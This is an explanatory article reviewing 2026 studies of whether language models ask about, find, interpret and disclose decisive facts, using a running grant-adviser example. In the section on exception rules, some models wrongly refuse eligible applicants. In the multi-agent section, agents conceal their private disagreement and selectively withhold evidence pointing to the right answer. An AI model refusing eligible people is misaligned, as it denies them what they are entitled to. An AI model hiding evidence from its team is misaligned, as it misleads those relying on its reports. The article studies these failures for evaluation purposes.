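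τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for an airline and a shop, allows a closer comparison. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customers, and GPT-5.2 always served them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

The simulated customers tended to give more information at once than people did. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the test too easy. But disclosure can't be the whole explanation, because UserLM-8b, a model trained specifically to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did, yet GPT-5.2 succeeded less often with it than with people. The researchers attribute this to UserLM-8b's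 difficulty in following complicated instructions.

In τ-Rec-Books, language models playing the reader had the opposite fault and revealed too little. Narasimhan and Narasimhan gave two models the same facts and disclosure rules as the program. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash interviewed them about mixed requests, they revealed all the facts they were allowed to share on request in about half of the attempts, compared with 84.7% for the program. They let slip a hidden requirement in at most 1.4% of attempts. The instructions may explain the contrast with τ-bench, where sharing details helps a simulated customer reach its goal, while the simulated reader has rules about what to withhold.

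A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to every simulated user. Even the choice of model to play the user can change the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer service model in τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

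They also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks. On tasks where GPT-4o had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. Part of that difference comes from selection, because the researchers chose these tasks because GPT-4o had failed them five times out of five. But selection is less likely to explain why the simulated customers matched some people better than others. The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

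### Checking a simulated patient against its facts

A simulated user can also get its own facts wrong. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a psychiatric patient and keeps the patient's facts separate from its willingness to talk. A sympathetic question can make the patient reveal more, and pressure can make it reveal less, but nothing the interviewer says can change the facts. For example, one patient has had low mood for five months and has seen less of other people for six. If the interviewer refers to "six months of low mood", the patient must not accept that figure.

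The profile also distinguishes between what is false and what it leaves open. If it doesn't mention medication, the patient isn't allowed to deny ever having taken any. Before each reply is sent, a verifier checks the patient's claims against the profile and can require a rewrite.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues had the same interviewer question PsyInterviewee and four simulated patients adapted from earlier work. They used 30 profiles and 25 replies per interview. Two judge models, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then compared the patients' claims with the profiles.

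The score for factual support starts at 5 and can't fall below 1. Each reply with an unsupported or contradicted claim lowers it by 0.8, 1.8 or 3 points, depending on how serious the worst error is, and each such reply after the first lowers it by another 0.2. A separate score measures whether the patient contradicted itself.

| Simulated patient | Factual support (Qwen) | Factual support (DeepSeek) | Self-consistency (Qwen) | Self-consistency (DeepSeek) |
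|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsyInterviewee | 3.68 | 2.31 | 4.53 | 4.60 |
| TalkDep-inspired | 2.69 | 1.12 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| SAPS | 1.71 | 1.37 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| PSYCHE | 1.30 | 1.00 | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| Patient-Ψ | 1.27 | 1.01 | 4.97 | 4.90 |

PSYCHE has the lowest possible score for factual support from DeepSeek and a perfect score for consistency. A simulated patient can invent a detail and then stick to it, so a tester who checks only for contradictions will miss the invention. In one interview, Patient-Ψ described having a friend or relative stay on the phone until she got home at night. Her profile includes checking her emergency contacts before going out, but not these calls.

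SAPS has a different fault. It is instructed to say no when it can't find the answer to a specific question in its profile, so it could deny an allergy that the profile's author forgot to mention. It might even deny one that is in the profile, if the lookup step failed to retrieve it.

The low scores look worse than they are, because three replies out of 25 with moderately serious errors are enough for a 1. But even PsyInterviewee's score from DeepSeek is about what a patient would get for one moderately serious error and one minor one. The two judges disagree a good deal about how faithful it is, and no mental health expert has reviewed their marks. Qwen3.7-Plus also played all the patients it judged, though this shouldn't favour PsyInterviewee over the others.

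The score for factual support doesn't measure when the patient discloses each fact. A patient who recited the entire profile in the first reply would get full marks, but couldn't be used to test whether a model asks about allergies. A tester also needs to check each disclosure against the rule that was supposed to control it.

### How each fault changes the measured rate

These faults don't all push the result in the same direction. For any one fact,

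elicitation rate = v + (1 − v) × q × a,

where v is the chance that the user volunteers the fact, q is the chance that the model asks about it if the user hasn't, and a is the chance that the user then reveals it. Only q describes the model.

Suppose again that when an owner doesn't mention an earlier grant, the grant adviser asks about one 40% of the time. A simulated owner should reveal the grant only when asked, so the correct rate of discovery is 40%.

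| Invented figures | v | a | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner follows the rule | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| Owner volunteers the grant in 30% of interviews | 0.3 | 1 | 58% |
| Owner denies the grant 25% of the time when asked | 0 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Owner does both | 0.3 | 0.75 | 51% |

When the other person volunteers too much, the models that ask least gain the most. An adviser that asks 90% of the time would gain only three points from the talkative owner, while this one gains 18. The τ-Rec-Books results fit this pattern: GPT-6.1 Sol did as well as any other model when readers volunteered everything, and worst when it had to ask. Withholding too much hurts the models that ask more. When language models played the reader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 7 to 10 points, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which asks less, changed by at most 1.2.

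A talkative simulated user can also hide the difference between routine and disqualifying facts. This adviser's rates were 70% for routine facts and 40% for the earlier grant when owners volunteered some routine facts but never the grant. If a simulated owner volunteers 90% of both, both rates rise to 94% and the results no longer show the problem.

Invented facts can lower an adviser's precision. If the simulated owner makes up an earlier grant, an adviser that correctly responds by advising against the application is recorded as raising a false alarm. The elicitation rate for the real hidden facts doesn't change, because the invented grant isn't one of them. But invented routine details can lower that rate indirectly, if the adviser uses its remaining questions to follow them up.

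## What happens when the fact is already in the documents?

Models can miss disqualifying facts even when they have the whole file, so failing to ask the right questions is not the only cause. Suppose the joinery's owner sends the grant adviser every document the firm has, and the only trace of the earlier grant is a payment on a two-year-old bank statement. The adviser can still fail in three ways: it may never open the statement, it may read the line and take the payment for ordinary income, or it may realise that the three-year bar applies but leave this out of its reply.

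The owner gets a warning only if the adviser avoids all three failures, so

chance of a warning = (chance of reaching the fact) × (chance of seeing what it implies, once reached) × (chance of telling the user, once seen).

If the three rates were, say, 95%, 50% and 90%, the adviser would warn 43% of barred firms. A better search tool that raised the first rate to 100% would increase this only to 45%, while raising the second rate to 90% would increase it to 77%. The bad advice looks the same whichever step failed, so a tester who reads only the reply won't know which step to fix.

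### Finding the right record

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested how well models search. They generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers and spread its data across simulated copies of ordinary business software, including Salesforce for contracts, Zendesk for support requests and Gong for recorded sales calls. They then gave questions about the company to *agents*, language models with tools for searching such systems.

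For eight of the questions, the correct answer depends on what the researchers call a *hidden fact*. Neither the question nor any document in the company's file store states this fact, and the records that the question asks about don't show it, but other data that the agent can read gives evidence for it. In the interview tests, by contrast, the model could get a hidden fact only from the simulated user.

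In one question, the agent must work out the service credit, a discount for poor service, that the company owes a customer called Dovewood Analytics. The contract record gives 0%. But at the end of a recorded call, the salesperson promised Dovewood five percentage points for every month of the contract in which it opened an urgent support ticket, up to a maximum of 15. Dovewood opened urgent tickets in four different months, which would make 20 points, so the cap applies and the correct credit is 15%. The agent also had to give the first month of the credit and the number of months it covered, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. Six models each tried the question three times in each of two set-ups, one of which let them run code. They got it right in 10 of 36 attempts.

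Claude Fable 5.1 did best over all eight questions, with 18 of 24 answers correct. GPT-6 Astra got 13, and none of the other four models got more than six. The stronger models had little trouble when the question or a company document stated every rule they needed. With code, the top four answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra's score on those questions rose from 8 without code to 24 with it, but on the hidden facts it scored 13 without code and 12 with it. Code couldn't help it with its main difficulty there, which was knowing which records and rules to use.

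Almost every agent failed two of the questions, which together received one correct answer in 72 attempts. (The paper's abstract gives 84, but twelve agents made three attempts at each question.) In one of them, a customer had received several renewal offers and signed one. Each offer gave the last day on which its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day the customer signed. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra searched less on these two questions than on any of the others. They averaged 7 to 17 tool calls, compared with 17 to 109 elsewhere, and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record, much as someone who guesses food poisoning may stop asking about a patient's vomiting.

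Gruenbaum and colleagues recorded how many searches each agent made but not which records it opened, so an agent may have read every offer and picked the wrong one. Dovewood had only 23 recorded calls, which an agent could easily have read if it had thought to look there. The word "actually" in the question about what Dovewood is owed also hints that the contract record is wrong. A real user who trusted the contract wouldn't give that hint.

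The results also come from a single generated company, and the researchers work for the firm that makes the benchmark. They haven't measured how well people do on the same questions.

### Reading a fact without seeing what it implies

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests models on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer or explaining why customers are leaving. The facts are easy to reach, since most tasks come with files of about 50 to 100 lines that contain every fact a practitioner would need. Maloo rewrote any line whose wording or position made it stand out. The model is then asked to produce a piece of work, with no indication of what kind of problem it is.

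In one task, a company has started paying its developers for finding bugs, and the number of bugs found has risen by 316%. The file also shows that in 67% of cases, the developer who found the bug had written the faulty code, so the scheme is paying people to create bugs and then find them. Every model still praised the scheme as a success.

Each task has 15 criteria, and a model that fails any of the five mandatory ones scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 16 models, passing 61 of the 219 tasks on which it could be scored (27.9%). On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the criteria for thoroughness, and mid-ranking models met 40% to 50%. A reader would see accurate figures and sensible detail, and might not notice that the work had missed the point. An interviewer who covers many topics can look good in the same way.

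All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates how often models miss the point, as it did when Rao and colleagues marked possible diagnoses. A model that met each of the five mandatory criteria 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 28% of the tasks. Some of the criteria are also debatable. One task asks for an improvement plan for a disruptive engineer who has sued a previous employer. A plan that includes feedback from colleagues fails, because the engineer could claim in court that they conspired against him. Some employment lawyers would probably agree with that criterion. No professionals have attempted the tasks, so we don't know how many they would pass. A single judge model marked all the work.

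Maloo writes that the same models explain the relevant concept correctly when asked directly, which would mean they have the knowledge but fail to apply it. But the paper reports no measurement of this, and lists as a limitation that nobody has rerun the tasks with a hint, which would help to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the tasks aren't simply too hard. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, failed 21 of the 47 tasks that GPT-5.4, a weaker model, passed. As Maloo acknowledges, chance could account for part of this, because a model may pass different tasks on each attempt.

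Maloo's own explanation is that models take what people tell them at face value. In another task, a sales executive presents 50 pages of gloomy market analysis to argue for a low target. The file shows that he has beaten his target by 14% every quarter and that a low target would guarantee his bonus. The models negotiated over the number, and none asked why he was suddenly so pessimistic. GPT-4o likewise accepted the diagnosis in the patient's question about "pregnancy sciatica", but in the sales task the models already had facts that gave them reason to doubt what they were told.

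### Applying rules with exceptions

A model might also find the right fact but apply the rule wrongly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this with 225 eligibility scenarios. The rules came from two parts of UK citizenship law, an invented law on spacecraft crews, and insurance wording for construction projects. The models received the full text of the rules and the applicant's details as a list of labelled fields, so they had nothing to search for.

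The spacecraft law has the hardest structure for an individual applicant:

- A crew member needs at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- Anyone aged 60 or over is exempt from this requirement.
- The age exemption doesn't apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant every time. The researchers call this kind of mistake *exception chain collapse*.

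| Share of scenarios answered wrongly | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizenship (99 scenarios) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spacecraft, March 2026 (68) | 10.3% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Spacecraft, April 2026 (68) | 1.5% | 11.8% | not retested |
| Construction insurance, March 2026 (58) | not tested | not tested | 3.4% |
| Construction insurance, April 2026 (74) | 0% | 2.7% | 0% |

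All the errors in the March tests were wrong refusals. The models overlooked a fact that removes a disqualification, which is the reverse of missing a disqualifying fact. But the kind of error depended on the instructions. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, its wrong refusals on the spacecraft rules fell from seven to four, but it wrongly approved 20 applicants, including one with 499 flight hours and others with expired medical certificates.

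Three of the four model set-ups did miss a disqualifying fact in one of the 20 harder insurance scenarios that the researchers added in April. They approved a claim for a project that was large enough to qualify for extra cover, even though an earlier condition had already excluded the claim.

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine as an alternative to letting models make these decisions. They also wrote some of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed, and withdrew an earlier finding that they couldn't reproduce. Claude Opus 4.6 went from seven errors to one within weeks, with the same model name and no announced update, so even accurate figures may soon be outdated.

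Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made very few mistakes in these tests by April, but passed only 28% and 21% of KWBench tasks. The tasks and scoring are too different for the size of that gap to mean much. Still, the gap suggests that both models can usually apply a complicated rule when it is given alongside the facts, and have more trouble recognising which facts matter without being given the rule.

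The grant adviser would probably notice a previous grant if it appeared in a form field labelled "grants received in the last three years". A line on a bank statement would be harder, because the adviser would have to connect it to the rule on its own.

### Seeing the fact and not telling the user

In customer service, the model often has information the customer doesn't. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied what models leave out of their replies in the simulated shop and airline from τ-bench.

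In one conversation, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop can only cancel the whole order. In one run, GPT-4o explained this and the customer decided to keep everything. In another run, GPT-4o had to write out private reasoning before each step. It only asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling, and the customer did so without knowing about the rule.

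The researchers divide such information into five types: corrections of something the customer wrongly believes, the available options, constraints on what the customer can do, the consequences of a decision, and useful details that the model looked up without being asked. When they compared failed conversations with successful ones about the same task, the failed ones most often lacked corrections and constraints. Constraints are the closest to disqualifying facts, since they can rule out what the customer wants.

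To test whether the missing information caused the failures, they took failed conversations by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, rewrote the model's message at the last point where the customer could still influence the outcome, and let the conversation continue. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model then made the right first change to the order or booking, and the share that succeeded.

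| What the researchers added to the message | Right first change | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words with no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The model's private reasoning from the failed conversation | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| The missing information, from a successful conversation | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Private reasoning from a successful conversation | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Supplying the missing information nearly doubled the share of correct first changes compared with adding padding, but it barely affected final success. Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of why these conversations failed.

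In the second row, adding the models' reasoning to the message did no better than adding padding. It should have helped if the models had generally worked out the important fact but left it out of the message, so this result suggests that the fact usually wasn't in the reasoning either. In the garden hose conversation, the reasoning that Li and colleagues print lists what the customer wants and what GPT-4o still has to confirm, but it doesn't mention that the shop can only cancel whole orders. GPT-4o may not have been thinking about the rule at all. Many of these omissions could therefore happen because the model doesn't recognize that a fact matters, even though it looks as if the model recognized this and still didn't mention the fact.

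The researchers also told the models to disclose relevant constraints, options and consequences before asking the customer to decide. In conversations with private reasoning, this instruction raised GPT-4o's success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59.2% to 62.6%. It might work by making the models more open, or by making them look for constraints in the first place.

#### Several agents with part of the evidence each

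Companies increasingly divide a large file among several agents, and a fact can also get lost between them. If one agent reads the joinery's accounts and another reads its past correspondence with funders, the second might have to report the earlier grant. Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem since 1985 with "hidden profile" tasks. Groups often choose wrongly in these tasks because they rely on what everyone knows instead of pooling what each member knows privately.

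*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of language models on tasks of this kind. All the agents in a team read a shared briefing that favours the wrong answer. Each agent also has private clues, which point to the right answer only when the team combines them. In every round, each agent posts a recommendation and at most one clue. The researchers also ask each agent for its answer privately, telling it that nobody will see the reply. An agent withholds dissent when it posts the majority's answer but gives a different one privately.

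They use a simple model of opinion change to work out when discussion can rescue a team that starts out mostly wrong. Let c be the share of disagreements in which an agent withholds its dissent, and let a be the chance that an agent that does so also adopts the majority's answer in private. Let γ be the rate at which agents who see dissent move to the right answer, minus the rate at which they move away from it. A small correct minority grows only if open dissent corrects agents faster than conformity converts them:

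(1 − c)γ > ca, which means c < γ / (γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55. The team can recover as long as its agents hide fewer than about 55% of their disagreements.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Discussion improved accuracy less as withholding rose relative to the threshold, although the relationship was unclear on one of four benchmarks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and made discussion more useful, while telling them to value cohesion did the opposite. When the researchers forced every dissenting agent to post the majority's answer, discussion had almost no benefit. Forcing agents to post their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had differed most.

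Agents can also withhold the evidence itself. Reasoning models hid their disagreements less often than GPT-4o-mini, but they tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini shared the decisive clues more often but used them less well. Agents had to leave some clues out because they could post only one per round, but their selection wasn't neutral. An agent that already believes the joinery should apply would tend to report the joinery's good record with funders before mentioning the earlier grant.

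### A test in which the model flagged every problem

The best evidence that models can find problems in a long record comes from the NHS, the UK's public health service. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, review the real records of 277 patients for medication problems. An experienced clinician then judged the model's reviews.

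| Result | Patients |
|---|---|
| Had a problem that needed action | 206 |
| Of these, the model flagged at least one problem | 206 (100%) |
| It also identified all the problems correctly | 121 (59%) |
| It also recommended the right action | 71 (34%) |
| Had no problem that needed action | 71 |
| Of these, the model correctly recommended nothing | 59 (83%) |

By the paper's headline figure, the model got everything right for 46.9% of the 277 patients. That includes 71 patients whose problems it fully resolved and 59 it rightly left alone. Among patients who had a problem, it got everything right for 34%.

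The perfect score for flagging is probably a little too high, because the clinician could see the model's conclusions while judging each case. When the researchers ran the model again on the same patients, it flagged 96.4% of those it had flagged before. From this they estimate that a rerun would flag about 199 of the 206 and correctly leave only about 45 of the other 71 unflagged. Even 199 of 206 is far better than models did at asking about past illnesses in AIPatient Arena.

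This task was easier because the model didn't have to ask for the history and its instructions told it to look for medication problems. In KWBench, nobody tells the model what kind of problem to look for. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different models and scored different things, but it suggests that models have more trouble realising for themselves that a fact matters than reading it. No study has followed the same facts through all three steps, so nobody can yet say how many are lost at each one.

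The model can also flag a patient without finding every disqualifying fact. A patient with three problems counts as flagged if the model finds one. For 28 patients, everything the model reported was correct, but it missed something else. It also did worse on complicated cases, with an average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

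Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures by the model. Only 25 were factual errors, such as treating a heart drug as though it contained an opioid. The other 153 came from misjudging the situation. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease had stopped taking four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting them all. This advice was suited to a younger patient and was wrong for her because she was frail, as her record showed. A clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it.

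Some of the 153 failures came from missing information rather than misreading. The records contained only coded entries, without the doctors' written notes, so they often didn't show why a specialist had chosen a drug or what the patient wanted from treatment. For 42 patients, the model recommended action when it should have found out more first. One was taking methotrexate with a painkiller that can interact with it. The model advised withholding the methotrexate, although this could have caused a serious condition to return and the safer step was to consult the specialist. The set-up required the model to make a recommendation from the record alone, so it couldn't ask for more information.

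## How can one tell a missing ability from a test that failed to bring it out?

The NHS test can't show whether the model would have asked about the missing facts if it had been able to. Many low scores are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Suppose the grant adviser asks about earlier grants in 20% of its interviews. Several different causes could produce that score. The adviser may never have learned the three-year rule, or it may have learned the rule but not recall it while discussing a machine. It may also recall the rule and advise without asking because the instructions seemed to call for a quick answer, or it may run out of turns.

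A tester can separate these explanations by changing the set-up and testing again. If a better prompt raises the rate to 50%, the adviser had an ability that the first test didn't bring out, and the capability elicitation gap is 30 points.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains why evaluators look for this gap. People can improve a finished model with better prompts or extra tools, so a test of the plain model may underestimate what they could get it to do. An evaluator worried about dangerous abilities therefore wants to know the most a model can do. The joinery's owner, who will type one message and follow the advice, has more reason to care about the 20%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes a similar distinction in its *February 2026 progress report*, which describes early work on what AI systems are likely to do in practice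 rather than what they can do.

Testers can also overestimate a model by wrongly treating some of its failures as spurious, as METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns. Suppose the grant adviser asks about earlier grants in 20 of 100 interviews. If a tester blames the simulated owner for 30 of the 80 failures and drops them from the count, the tester will report 20 out of 70, or 29%. That figure is correct only if the simulated owner was at fault in all 30.

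### What published tests leave out

Readers often can't judge how hard the researchers tried to bring an ability out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to examine 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. For most papers the model read only the title and abstract, but it could process the full text of 4,766.

Among the full texts that reported tests of a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether the mode was on. Among the full texts that reported tests of a model that could use tools, 5.6% stated whether it had access to any. Only 1.18% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

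These figures measure what researchers reported, and some may have used good settings without mentioning them. Nobody knows how many of the tests failed to bring out what the model could do. In their study of diagnosis, for example, Rao and colleagues ran the models with optional reasoning switched off, and they reported this, so readers can allow for it.

Researchers also tend to test models that are behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind the best model on the market at the time of the test. That is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

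The size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't include the dates of their tests. The researchers assumed a delay of 180 days between testing and publication. If the true delay was a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and if there was no delay, it rises to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. If a test gets nine settings slightly wrong, and each mistake independently costs a tenth of the model's performance, the model will show only

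0.9⁹ = 39%

of what it can do. Gringras and Salahshoor try to illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by working down from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to an estimated 9.9% after nine downgrades. Only three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the 9.9% is little more than a guess. They also stress that they reran none of the tests. Their audit can't show how many published conclusions would change under better conditions.

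### Six checks on one missed fact

A tester who has found one fact the model missed can find where the model loses it by starting with the easiest version of the task and removing help until the model fails. Suppose the tester does this for the grant adviser with 100 barred firms.

| What the tester does | What the adviser must do | Success (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which firms the scheme excludes | Know the three-year rule | 98% |
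| Adds the earlier grant to the owner's message | Change its advice to "don't apply" | 95% |
| Asks for a plan of ten questions to put to the firm | Include one about earlier grants | 60% |
| Runs the normal interview | Ask about earlier grants | 20% |
| Runs the interview with twice as many turns | Ask about earlier grants | 22% |
| Runs it with a general reminder to look for anything that could change the advice | Ask about earlier grants | 50% |

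This adviser knows the rule and uses the fact when given it. Its success falls by 35 points when it has to think of the question itself, and by another 40 when it has to ask it during a conversation. Extra turns recover almost nothing, so the turn limit doesn't explain the drop. The reminder recovers 30 of the last 40 points, which suggests that the adviser often could have asked but tended not to. A reminder may not help much with the 40 firms whose plans never mentioned earlier grants.

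If the adviser had instead scored 30% on the first check, it probably wouldn't know this scheme, and better interviewing wouldn't help until it had the rules. If it had scored 98% on the first check and 40% on the second, it would be ignoring the earlier grant even after hearing about it, so teaching it to ask would help little.

The tester needs to run each check in a new conversation. Otherwise the question about excluded firms would introduce the three-year rule, and the adviser would do better on the later checks. The second check also needs some eligible firms, including twins that received a grant from a different scheme, to catch an adviser that tells everybody not to apply. The ten-question limit is important because a plan with eighty questions would include earlier grants simply by asking about so many things.

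With 100 firms, a drop from 98% to 95% is only three firms and could easily be chance. The tester should also compare each firm's plan with its interview. Suppose the adviser asked about earlier grants in 20 interviews. The question is in the plans for 60% of all firms, so if planning and asking were unrelated, it would be in about 12 of those 20 firms' plans. If it is in all 20, the plans probably show what the adviser is able to think of, and the adviser fails to ask some of it in the interviews. If it is in only about 12, a good plan is little help in predicting what the adviser will ask.

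### Knowing the answer and finding the question

Real models showed the same kind of loss with Hua and colleagues' vomiting patient. They understood the danger of the skipped insulin but hardly ever asked the question that would have revealed the diabetes. Maloo claims that models can explain a concept they failed to apply. That would count as a result on the first check, but the paper reports no measurement of it.

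*QuestBench* was designed to separate the ability to solve a problem from the ability to work out what to ask. In its logic puzzles, the model gets a few facts about Alice and rules such as "if Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn". It must work out which further fact would settle whether she has some other trait. In the planning puzzles, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked.

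The model chooses its question from a list, which averages 38 options in logic and 46 in planning. Random guessing would take about six tries to find a useful question in logic and about eighteen in planning. The best scores were 49.9% in logic, from o1-preview, and 47.3% in planning, from an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These scores are well above chance but far below those of a simple search program, which got 99.8% in logic and 93.9% in planning when allowed to look ten steps back from the goal.

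Those scores include puzzles that the models might have failed even with nothing missing. The researchers therefore put the missing fact back, had most of the models try the complete puzzles, and recalculated each model's score using only the puzzles it could solve. In planning, the best score rose to 53.8%. In logic, the best recalculated score was 38.5%, and every model's score stayed almost the same.

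The planning result is good evidence that a model can solve a problem and still not know what to ask. The logic result is weaker evidence. A logic puzzle could have several complete versions, each with a true-or-false answer. The puzzle counted as solved if the model got any one of them right, so guessing would often be enough. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, solved 1,101 of the 1,150 puzzles by this measure but chose the right question 0.1% of the time. All the models tested date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

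*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* extends the logic puzzles to cases where several facts are missing, and tests newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It reports that the models answer correctly when given all the missing facts, so they would pass the second check.

The models also detected that facts were missing, classing an incomplete puzzle as complete only 0.6% of the time. But they underestimated how many were missing. When a puzzle lacked two facts, their counts were too low about four times as often as too high. When the models had to name exactly the facts they needed, none got more than 40% of the puzzles right with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling them the number of missing facts helped only a little.

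An adviser like this would know to ask the joinery's owner questions. But it might decide it had heard enough after asking about turnover and staff numbers, and never ask about the earlier grant.

The same benchmark scores such interviews on *final sufficiency*, which records whether the facts a model obtained are enough to settle the answer, whatever answer it then gives. This is useful because a model can be right by luck. On MediQ, the set of medical questions where models almost never abstained, a 30-billion-parameter model gets roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. The benchmark also runs each puzzle with every possible hidden answer, so a model gains nothing by always guessing the most likely one.

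#### Would more turns help?

In the logic puzzles and a set of gene-regulation problems, models generally got enough information more often when they had more turns. Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns also tended to work better than asking them all at once, presumably because each answer can guide the next question.

A poor first question did little harm if the second asked for a needed fact. In those conversations, 12 of 14 models ended up with enough information almost as often as when the first question was right, with a difference of no more than five percentage points. The comparison leaves out conversations in which both questions missed, so it shows only that a model can recover from one bad question.

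Models don't always use all the turns they have. On a set of school mathematics problems, they did worse when they had to ask about one quantity at a time, because they often stopped early and guessed. A tester who offers the grant adviser more turns should therefore record how many it uses. If it stops after four questions whether the limit is ten or twenty, the limit can't be the cause of its failure.

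In problems built from clinical decision trees, models that asked questions in the wrong order also gave less accurate answers, even when they eventually had every fact. Models still made mistakes when given the guidelines word for word. This is a reason to be careful with the first check, because a model can be given the rule and still not use it to choose its questions.

#### Would a reminder help?

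The researchers also read the models' reasoning before the first question. Models that mentioned the facts they needed were more likely to obtain enough information later, while general remarks that something was missing were almost unrelated to success. This is some reason to think that a reminder saying only that information may be incomplete would help little.

However, a reminder of that kind helped a great deal in τ-Rec-Books, probably because one broad question was enough there. In the logic puzzles, a model must choose which of dozens of facts to ask about. A reminder can make it ask more questions, but it may still ask about the wrong facts.

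Search tools that use language models seem to have trouble deciding to ask users for clarification. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports on DiscoBench, a benchmark from Tencent and Tsinghua University in which models research ambiguous requests over many steps. The models' main problem was failing to ask the user what the request meant. Searching repeatedly often did worse than guessing.

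### Hints that give the fact away

The last of the grant adviser's checks uses a reminder that doesn't mention grants. Suppose the tester replaces it with "Ask whether the firm has had this grant before", and the adviser now asks in 99% of interviews. This shows that the adviser follows instructions, but not that it can discover the question, because the tester supplied it. The new reminder also wouldn't help a firm that is barred because it owes tax.

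Vaguer hints can leak the answer too. A tester who didn't already know about the earlier grant would be unlikely to write "Check the firm's funding history", even though it sounds general. You can check for this by trying the same hint on firms that are barred for other reasons, such as unpaid tax. If the hint raises the detection rate for earlier grants from 20% to 90% but leaves the rate for unpaid tax at 20%, it gave away what to look for. If both rates rise, the hint improved the adviser's search more generally.

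A tester who tries twenty reminders and reports the best result will also overstate the adviser's ability, because some reminders will do well on those firms by luck. The tester can avoid this by choosing the reminder using one set of firms and reporting its result on another.

Hints that name the fact can still be useful. If the adviser doesn't ask about the fact even when directly told to, something more basic is wrong, such as a set-up that prevents it from asking questions at all. A developer who only needs the adviser to screen for one known disqualifying fact may be satisfied if it follows the instruction.

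### Probabilities that the output doesn't show

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and many tests have it print the most likely one every time. Suppose that when the owner hasn't mentioned earlier grants, the grant adviser has a 40% chance of asking about them and a 60% chance of answering immediately. In such a test, it will never ask. But if the chance of asking falls to 5% when the owner has already ruled out an earlier grant, the adviser is responding to the missing information, even though it answers immediately in both cases.

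Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, looked for hidden signals of this kind in small models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models made routine decisions for a larger AI system. In one task, a model had to call a software tool or decline if no tool suited the request. The smallest model declined only 24.7% of the requests that no tool suited, because it nearly always called one.

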